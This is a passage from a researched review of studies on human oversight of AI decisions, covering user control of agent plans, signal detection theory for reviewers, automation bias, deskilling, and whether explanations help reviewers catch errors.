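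The researchers analysed data from 248 people recruited online, in four groups of 60 to 64. One group had no control and only received the plan and the results. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could not edit the plan but supervised its execution. At each step, they saw the agent's proposed action and could let it proceed, send feedback to get a new proposal, or specify an action themselves. The fourth group controlled both stages. Everyone earned an extra 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result.

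After seeing or editing each plan, people answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He et al. counted a person's trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with a quality score of 5 out of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. They also asked a similar question about the execution and compared the answers with whether the result was correct.

Calibrated trust in plans averaged 0.51 in the group with no control and 0.50 in each of the other three groups. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 0.50. In the two groups that couldn't edit, people trusted flawed and good plans at the same rate, 87%.

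Control had no significant effect on general trust in the agent either, which He and colleagues measured with a questionnaire at the end of the study. Most people used the control they had. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and of the 124 who supervised execution, 114 changed at least one action.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan (no control) | Correct result (no control) | Correct result (control of both stages) |
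|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 22% |

The way He and colleagues scored trust in plans is open to question. They asked people whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome, but marked the answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan was flawed but still worked 78% of the time, so it seems harsh to count everyone who trusted it as wrong. Participants' trust would still look inaccurate if it were marked against outcomes, because they trusted the Japan plan, which almost never worked, slightly more often than the credit card plan.

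### What users did to the plans and actions

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans. The three good plans started at 5 out of 5 and fell to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. Editing did the most harm in the alarm task. The agent set the alarms correctly 95% and 89% of the time in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, compared with 75% and 82% in the two that could. Editing also made users' trust in the alarm plan less accurate, and this was the only task in which it significantly affected calibrated trust.

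Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. The user wanted two transactions, and the agent had put both in one step. It performed one action per step, so it always left one out. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people noticed the problem. Average plan quality rose from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, and the share of correct results rose from zero to 10% or 13%.

Supervising execution clearly helped in one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. To compare the groups fairly, He and colleagues left out cases in which editing had made the plan worse. Among the remaining cases, only 23% of trips were correct in each of the two groups that supervised execution and could correct the choice, compared with 6% and 4% in the two groups that didn't supervise it.

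Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct in the group with no control and 56% in the group with the most control, but the difference was not significant. Users corrected some of the agent's mistakes and made some of their own.

People judged results better than they judged plans. Calibrated trust in execution was between 0.64 and 0.66 in every group, whereas trusting every result would have scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so people apparently recognised some bad results. But those who had supervised every action were no better at judging results than those who had supervised none. People who described themselves as more experienced with automatic assistants were slightly worse.

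Control also took effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising execution raised effort. People with control over a stage were less confident about that stage than people without it. Calibration scores did not improve, so there is no evidence that this extra doubt was concentrated on the flawed plans and results.

### Why flawed plans looked right

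He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. Each was a tidy numbered list that covered most of the request. One participant wrote that "the plans look nice" and found nothing to improve. Another mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine, but later realised that a couple needed more work.

The currency plan shows how a careful reader can miss a flaw. A human assistant told to buy euros and sell dollars in the same step would do both. The step fails only because this agent performs one action per step. The tutorial explained that rule, but to spot the problem, users had to work out how the software would handle the instruction instead of relying on its ordinary meaning, and knowing a lot about currency would not have helped them do that.

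Users who discovered the flaw later couldn't fix it either, because they couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while users are still editing the plan. They also suggest a trial run, after which users could decide whether the plan or the execution needs their attention. Both ideas would give users better evidence for their judgments as well as more ways to intervene.

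The explanation is reasonable but untested. He and colleagues did not compare the tidy plans with untidy ones that had the same flaws, so people may have missed the flaws for another reason, such as not wanting to spend time on a task worth 5 pence.

### Would the result hold for today's agents?

Participants in the experiment could not lose money or miss a flight, and people may read a plan more carefully when it involves their own bank account. The participants were also new to the agent and saw each task once, whereas someone who uses the same agent for months could learn which tasks it gets wrong.

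GPT-3.5-turbo is also far weaker than the models behind current agents. It produced a wrong result for about a third of the good plans, and in nearly half of those failures it had at some point failed to produce a valid action. A newer agent would avoid many of these errors, and probably the merged currency step as well. But control wouldn't necessarily be more useful with a better agent. If more of the agent's plans are good, users have fewer to fix and more that their edits could make worse, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

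All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk. The score of 0.50 also depends on the mix of plans. If five of the six had been good, trusting all of them would have scored 0.83, and users who read the plans just as carelessly would have seemed to have well-calibrated trust.

### Other kinds of control

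Raees and Papangelis identify users' ability to change or contest an AI system's output as one of the gaps in research on appropriate reliance. A few newer studies are relevant to this gap, and they differ in what users could control.

Letting people experiment with a model before they rely on it might make their trust more accurate. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. In a practice round of five mushrooms, about half had a chart that let them change a mushroom's features and see how the model's prediction changed. The rest saw the same kind of chart but couldn't alter it. For each of 20 new mushrooms, everyone then chose whether to decide for themselves or let the AI decide without seeing its answer. They gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones.

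Experimenting with the model, one form of control, did not significantly change how much people said they trusted it after practice, or how often they delegated a decision to it. They delegated only 35% of decisions, although the AI was wrong about 20% of the time and they were wrong about 45% of the time when they decided for themselves. More accurate trust would have meant delegating more. By the end, most people reported some tendency to trust the model, even though they had made most of the decisions themselves.

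People who steer an agent may come to trust it more and check it less. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants could revise the plan of a system of several AI agents. They rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and their trust in the system at 5.5 while working with it. These ratings measure different things, and comparing them doesn't show that steering increased trust. Participants often checked intermediate results early on, but did so less in the second half of the session as they hurried to finish. Nothing suggests that the system had become more reliable by then.

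The most encouraging result comes from giving users control less often. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared agents that could use a user's personal information when writing responses. One version let users control every response. Another acted by itself but handed control to the user when it detected something potentially sensitive. People with the second version felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks of private information than people who controlled every response.

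A likely reason is that each handover showed users where to look. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to find the one bad step in a plan without any such hint. But if the agent doesn't recognise a piece of information as sensitive, it won't hand over to the user, and a user who has learned to wait for the handover may be less likely to notice the leak.

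## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but they also overturn some of its correct decisions. People who edited an AI agent's plans did both, and the Zurich participants who changed a model's estimates made them slightly less accurate overall. Whether review improves accuracy depends on how often reviewers do each and how often the system is wrong.

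### Hits, misses and false alarms

Engineers and psychologists developed *signal detection theory* for tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who review AI. Here the signal is an error in the system's output, and each review has one of four results.

| | Reviewer overturns the decision | Reviewer lets it stand |
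|---|---|---|
| The system was wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The system was right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The *hit rate* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns.

Both rates depend on the reviewer's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell wrong decisions from right ones) and *threshold* (how much evidence of an error they need before they act). Langer and colleagues call the tendency to report errors "response bias". The benefits caseworker's 95% agreement target will probably raise her threshold. She will then have fewer false alarms and fewer hits, but she will be no better at telling which decisions are wrong. If the office taught her that the software mishandles irregular pay, her sensitivity would improve, and she could catch more errors without overturning more correct decisions.

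Reviewers' decision thresholds can change without affecting their accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that a system's design can cause such a change even in subject-matter experts.

The theory also covers unfair decisions, but only after somebody has chosen a standard of fairness. Suppose a bank's software approves the same share of men and women, but turns down more women than men who would have repaid. A reviewer who looks for equal approval rates will find nothing wrong, while one who looks for equal treatment of good borrowers will object, and nobody can say which is right until the bank picks a standard.

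### When review makes a system less accurate

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. Because there are only two options, overturning a decision always either corrects an error or creates one.

Wrong decisions fixed: 60% of 20 = 12

Right decisions broken: 5% of 980 = 49

Right decisions after review: 980 + 12 − 49 = 943

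Review lowers accuracy from 98.0% to 94.3%, even though the reviewer is 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. There are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so even with a low false alarm rate, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

To generalise this, let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Review fixes a share *He* of all decisions and breaks a share *F*(1 − *e*). It improves accuracy only if *He* is greater than *F*(1 − *e*), which rearranges to:

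*H* / *F* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

For a reviewer to fix more decisions than they break, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate must exceed the number of right decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. In the example, the reviewer's ratio is 12, but it would need to exceed 49. Even if the reviewer caught every error, they would fix 20 decisions and break 49. With a hit rate of 60%, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 1.2%.

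The same reviewer could be very useful with a worse system:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Ratio needed | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 12 | 49 | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| 77 | 12 | 46 | 46 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 200 | 4 | 120 | 40 | 80.0% | 88.0% |

So an office that upgrades its software without changing how it reviews decisions could turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one.

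The reviewer could respond by raising their threshold and overturning only the most obvious errors. The theory usually assumes that the evidence of error follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong decisions. Under that assumption, the best threshold for this reviewer is so strict that they overturn about 3 of the 20 wrong decisions and 1 of the 980 right ones, which raises accuracy only to 98.1%.

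These sums treat all errors as equally bad. If the system decides whether patients with chest pain need to be seen, wrongly sending someone home is much worse than giving someone an unnecessary appointment. A reviewer who corrects 12 wrong decisions and makes 49 correct ones wrong is still worth having if each correction prevents more than about four times as much harm as each new error causes. Accuracy figures alone don't show whether this is so, so an organisation also needs to know what kinds of errors its reviewers fix and introduce.

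Real reviewers can have much lower ratios than the one in the example. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a ratio of 4.4. Reviewers with those rates would improve a yes-or-no system only if it was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. The experts caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

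When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also spot a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29% of the time.

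### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on whether people improve AI systems. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer would.

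To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

| Combination compared with the better of human or AI alone | Hedges' g |
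|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than the human alone | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The difference between the two types of task was significant, though only 34 results came from creative tasks. Who was better alone mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

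| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Since the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to improve on its accuracy. They managed this with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. This would be a problem for oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it does the task better than their staff.

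Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, not the generative systems that write text and code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI separately, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies is reassuring.

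People can lose accuracy by overruling an AI system. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw the verdicts of a 90% accurate model were right only 76% of the time. They would have been right about 89% of the time if they had accepted its verdicts. People are generally poor at detecting lies, so they had little basis for overruling the model.

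These averages don't show that organisations should do without reviewers. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office or hospital. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly ambitious aims for oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either the person or the system could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested the third, which is the most demanding. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be valuable if they can take over during a breakdown or stop a rare disaster.

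### Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes as errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, someone follows the system's wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them.

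Radiologists have made both kinds of mistake in experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
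|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers made the suggestions wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be, and no patient's health was at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice.

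The study of omission was smaller, with ten British breast-screening readers examining 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken a missing prompt as a sign that nothing was there.

Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, those given some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to follow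 advice when unsure.

Checking less carefully can also be a reasonable response to a system that is usually right. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters with the help of a simulated model that drew boxes around likely targets. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall but were more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter. Those who recognised that a model was poor searched more thoroughly and found more of the targets it had missed. If a system is right 98% of the time, 49 of every 50 careful checks will find no mistake, so people understandably check less carefully and become more likely to miss the one mistake.

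People also reject good advice, and In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives several reasons. Reviewers underestimate AI's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and tend to trust human judgment more. They also want to contribute, and a person who is legally responsible for a decision may feel that just approving the system's answer isn't doing the job, even when approving it would be the most accurate choice. In-Mind suggests this is especially relevant where the law requires human oversight.

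Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones, and telling them to trust the system would do the reverse. Either instruction changes how readily reviewers accept suggestions without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

### Rare errors and long hours of watching

Good systems make few errors, and people are generally worse at finding rare things. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The paper cites experiments on *vigilance*, the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens, in which people found a smaller share of rare signals than of common ones. Those signals appeared only briefly, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A caseworker's files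 also stay on the screen, but she has only two minutes for each, so the vigilance findings may still apply to her.

Working conditions can make it harder for reviewers to catch mistakes. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting output quickly. Reviewers who have interest and time can still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent, and they were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

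In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can undermine the people who supervise it. Designers automate a process because they expect a machine to do it better than a person. They then leave the person to watch the machine and take over in abnormal conditions, which are usually the hardest to handle. But the machine now does the ordinary work that would have prepared the person to take over.

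Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, separate three problems that people often run together. An expert who hasn't been following what the system is doing has an *out-of-the-loop problem*. A reviewer who defers to the system has automation bias. A reviewer who has become worse at the task has lost skill. These need different remedies, since a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's situation needs information, while one who has forgotten how to fly by hand needs practice. (Despite the name, somebody who must approve every decision can have an out-of-the-loop problem, if they approve decisions without following what led to them.)

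Even an alert and skilled reviewer may be unable to see errors that show up only across many cases. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians hadn't recognised how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. To discover a problem like this, someone has to count the misses and false alarms across the whole hospital.

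### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors there still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

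The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the doctors had become worse at looking, they would also be worse at spotting adenomas that the AI missed.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. Researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or to avoid it for the whole period, and the patients before and after differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this makes the decline more striking. But Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre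 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

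| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change.

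Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it might be more a habit of looking less carefully than a loss of ability. A habit would be easier to reverse, but that wouldn't help patients examined in the meantime. The studies also used different measures, since the Norwegian one didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

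Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how an organisation might sensibly let its staff lose skill when an automated checker that sometimes breaks down helps them look for errors. In their illustration, staff with the best checker catch 99.3% of errors while it works, compared with 86.8% for staff with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker gains so little from its staff's own skill that it stops paying for them to practise. When the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the weakest checker. They would catch 50.6% if they flagged possible errors more readily, accepting a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%.

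These figures are hypothetical, but some regulators already require people to maintain their skills. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass a test every year. The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to competent people, but as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

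### When reviewers know something the system doesn't

Review works best when the reviewer has evidence that the system lacks. This was true of the company experts who improved computer forecasts of demand by making large adjustments, and it may have been true of the child welfare staff in Allegheny County who overrode a screening tool's errors.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents and a person ran three X-ray experiments together. The person detected 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These shares are low, but the person often caught errors that required scientific judgment, whereas the agents mostly found problems by reading code and logs. For instance, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one structure in the material and away from another, which led the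 agents to find and correct a bias in how they chose what to measure.

It also helps if the reviewer can check the system's output easily. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support raised the share of cancers detected from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in the false alarm rate, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial shows that people and AI can work well together on this kind of task, but it didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists added.

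Physicians have had less success using AI for open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a proposed diagnosis is harder for a physician to check than a marked spot is for a radiologist, because the physician has to redo much of the reasoning while the radiologist only has to look. This is plausible, though neither trial tested it.

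The payslips give the benefits caseworker new evidence and a fairly quick way to check the software's decisions. The software is wrong about 20 of her 200 files. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% would fix 12 decisions and break 9, a net gain of 3 correct decisions. Suppose that 8 of the 20 errors involve late wages, and that she overrules the software only when the payslips prove it wrong. She would then fix 8 decisions instead of 12 but break none, a net gain of 8. She would stay within her manager's limit of ten overrules, but she would need more than two minutes to read the payslips.

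## What helps reviewers judge for themselves?

The benefits caseworker would catch more mistakes if something prompted her to open the payslips. The software could give its reasons, hold back its answer until she has made up her own mind, or make her pause before she accepts it. Her manager could also change her working conditions. Any of these might affect the accuracy of her decisions, the number of wrong recommendations she accepts and her trust in the software, sometimes in different directions. Explanations, the most popular remedy, often lead people to accept more advice without making their decisions more accurate.

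### Do explanations expose errors?

Explanations are meant to help reviewers notice when a system's reasons are bad, and this could clearly work in some cases. If the classifier that told wolves from huskies had highlighted the snow in each photograph, anyone could have seen that it was ignoring the animal.

Researchers seldom test whether explanations help. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 (0.7%) backed up their claims with tests on people, according to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*. The existing tests can be hard to interpret. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that when explanations improve accuracy, they may only have convinced people to trust the AI blindly, which improves accuracy whenever the AI is better than they are.

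*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) dealt with this problem by counting right and wrong overrides separately. In the experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning 5 pence for each right answer. An AI system recommended an answer every time and was right for 8 of the 14. Its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

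One group saw only the recommendations. Another group also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the rest saw the recommendations with highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The researchers had trained two models to produce these highlights and picked biographies for which both models recommended the same answer, so only the highlights differed between groups.

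Explanations did not improve accuracy. People were right 59.5% of the time without them, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered words, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

The highlights did change how often people overruled the AI. According to Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words highlighted overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted, because they suspected gender bias. But they were no better at picking which recommendations to overrule. In signal detection terms, the highlights changed people's threshold but not their sensitivity.

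Schoeffer and colleagues asked participants about fairness, not trust. People thought the AI was less fair when they saw gendered words, and those who thought it less fair overruled it more often, though no more accurately. When they overruled it, they labelled more women as professors, including some who were teachers, which narrowed the gap between the error rates for men and women. Seeing job-related words widened that gap, because those words made equally stereotyped recommendations seem acceptable.

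*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) similarly reports that explanations helped people notice bias when a model used a protected feature such as gender directly, but not when it used a proxy, a feature correlated with gender. Telling people about the correlation helped them notice bias from proxies.

### Explanations in fluent prose

A language model can write out reasons in full sentences, which are easier to follow than a set of highlighted words. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how such reasons affect reviewers. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations entered in a social-impact challenge run through MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI system's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and some saw the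 recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared the evaluators' 3,002 decisions with the verdicts of an expert panel.

Evaluators who had the AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone, and the rationales brought no further improvement. In a newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the evaluators who saw the recommendation without a rationale made better decisions.

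The rationales also reduced what Lane and colleagues call *productive overrides*, in which a person spots a wrong recommendation and rejects it. Evaluators followed more of the AI's recommendations to reject, and so turned down more ideas that the experts would have kept. Overall agreement with the AI was about 75% in both groups that had it, against 54% for people working alone, according to the company Okoone. If those figures are right, the rationales mainly affected which recommendations people followed. (All of this takes the experts' verdicts as correct, although nobody yet knows which of the ideas would have succeeded.)

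Persuasive wording could make it harder for reviewers to judge for themselves. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were. In 20 cases, each of 320 people judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

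Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with even a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The extremely persuasive style was less effective at increasing reliance, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A further analysis suggested that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Participants also reported how confident they were in each decision, and explanations did not make that confidence a better guide to whether the decision was correct.

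People may also barely read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and usually an explanation, then answered again. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's contribution. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown it missed the instruction.

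The researchers admit they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in an easy case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent roughly 46% less time on the AI's answer when it matched their own. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the system is therefore especially unlikely to read the explanation that might reveal it.

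Explanations can help people who are able to use them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which explanations improved accuracy when they complemented information participants already had, although participants undervalued these explanations. Expertise probably matters too. Orson Xu, lead author of a study of medical AI, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. For the benefits office, this suggests an explanation that points the caseworker to something she can check ("one deposit, three times the usual amount") rather than arguing that the claimant's income has risen.

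### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may read the file looking for evidence that fits it. If she decides first, she has to weigh the evidence for herself, and she can then take a second look at the files where her answer differs from the software's. Her first answers also give the office a record of how well she does without help. But she may become attached to her own answer and reject good advice.

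*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments mostly favoured this two-step procedure. Veterinary radiologists who judged an image before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with it. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people who decided first did better than people who immediately saw the AI's answer and an explanation. Spillner and colleagues point out that better performance doesn't prove better judgment either, since people may simply have agreed more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

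Their own experiment used the same task of predicting which students would drop out. The 298 participants each judged 15 students from a table of grades, family background and tuition payments. The simulated AI gave the right answer for 11 of the 15. About half the participants saw its answer immediately, while the others had to submit their own answer first. In each group, some also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's answer.

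The two-step procedure increased over-reliance, making the odds that someone would accept a wrong answer about 1.6 times as high as when people saw the AI's answer from the start. Explanations made no significant difference to over-reliance. Across the whole experiment, final decisions were right 73% of the time, as often as the AI. People in the two-step groups had been right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's answers, so the advice helped them, but they were no more accurate than the AI.

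Trust followed a different pattern:

| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | AI's answer shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with higher trust when people had decided first, and with lower trust when they hadn't. Both differences were small, but the contrast between the two procedures was statistically significant. This contrast may be one reason studies disagree about whether explanations raise trust. The higher trust did not come with better resistance to wrong answers.

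There are two possible explanations for why deciding first would make people accept more mistakes, but no direct evidence for either. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already put effort into a case were more open to advice about it. The procedure could also entrench mistakes that the person and the AI share, because someone who sees the AI repeat their wrong answer may take it as a second opinion in their favour. In the 2025 study, when the AI confirmed people's first answer, they dropped it in only 0.68% of cases.

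The result is also less solid than the number of participants suggests, because it depends on just four wrong answers, which everyone saw. The decisions affected no real students, and participants earned the same £3 however well they did. The result shows that deciding first isn't a dependable safeguard, but not that it usually backfires. The radiologists, professionals with good reason to trust their own first reading, may be a better model for many reviewers.

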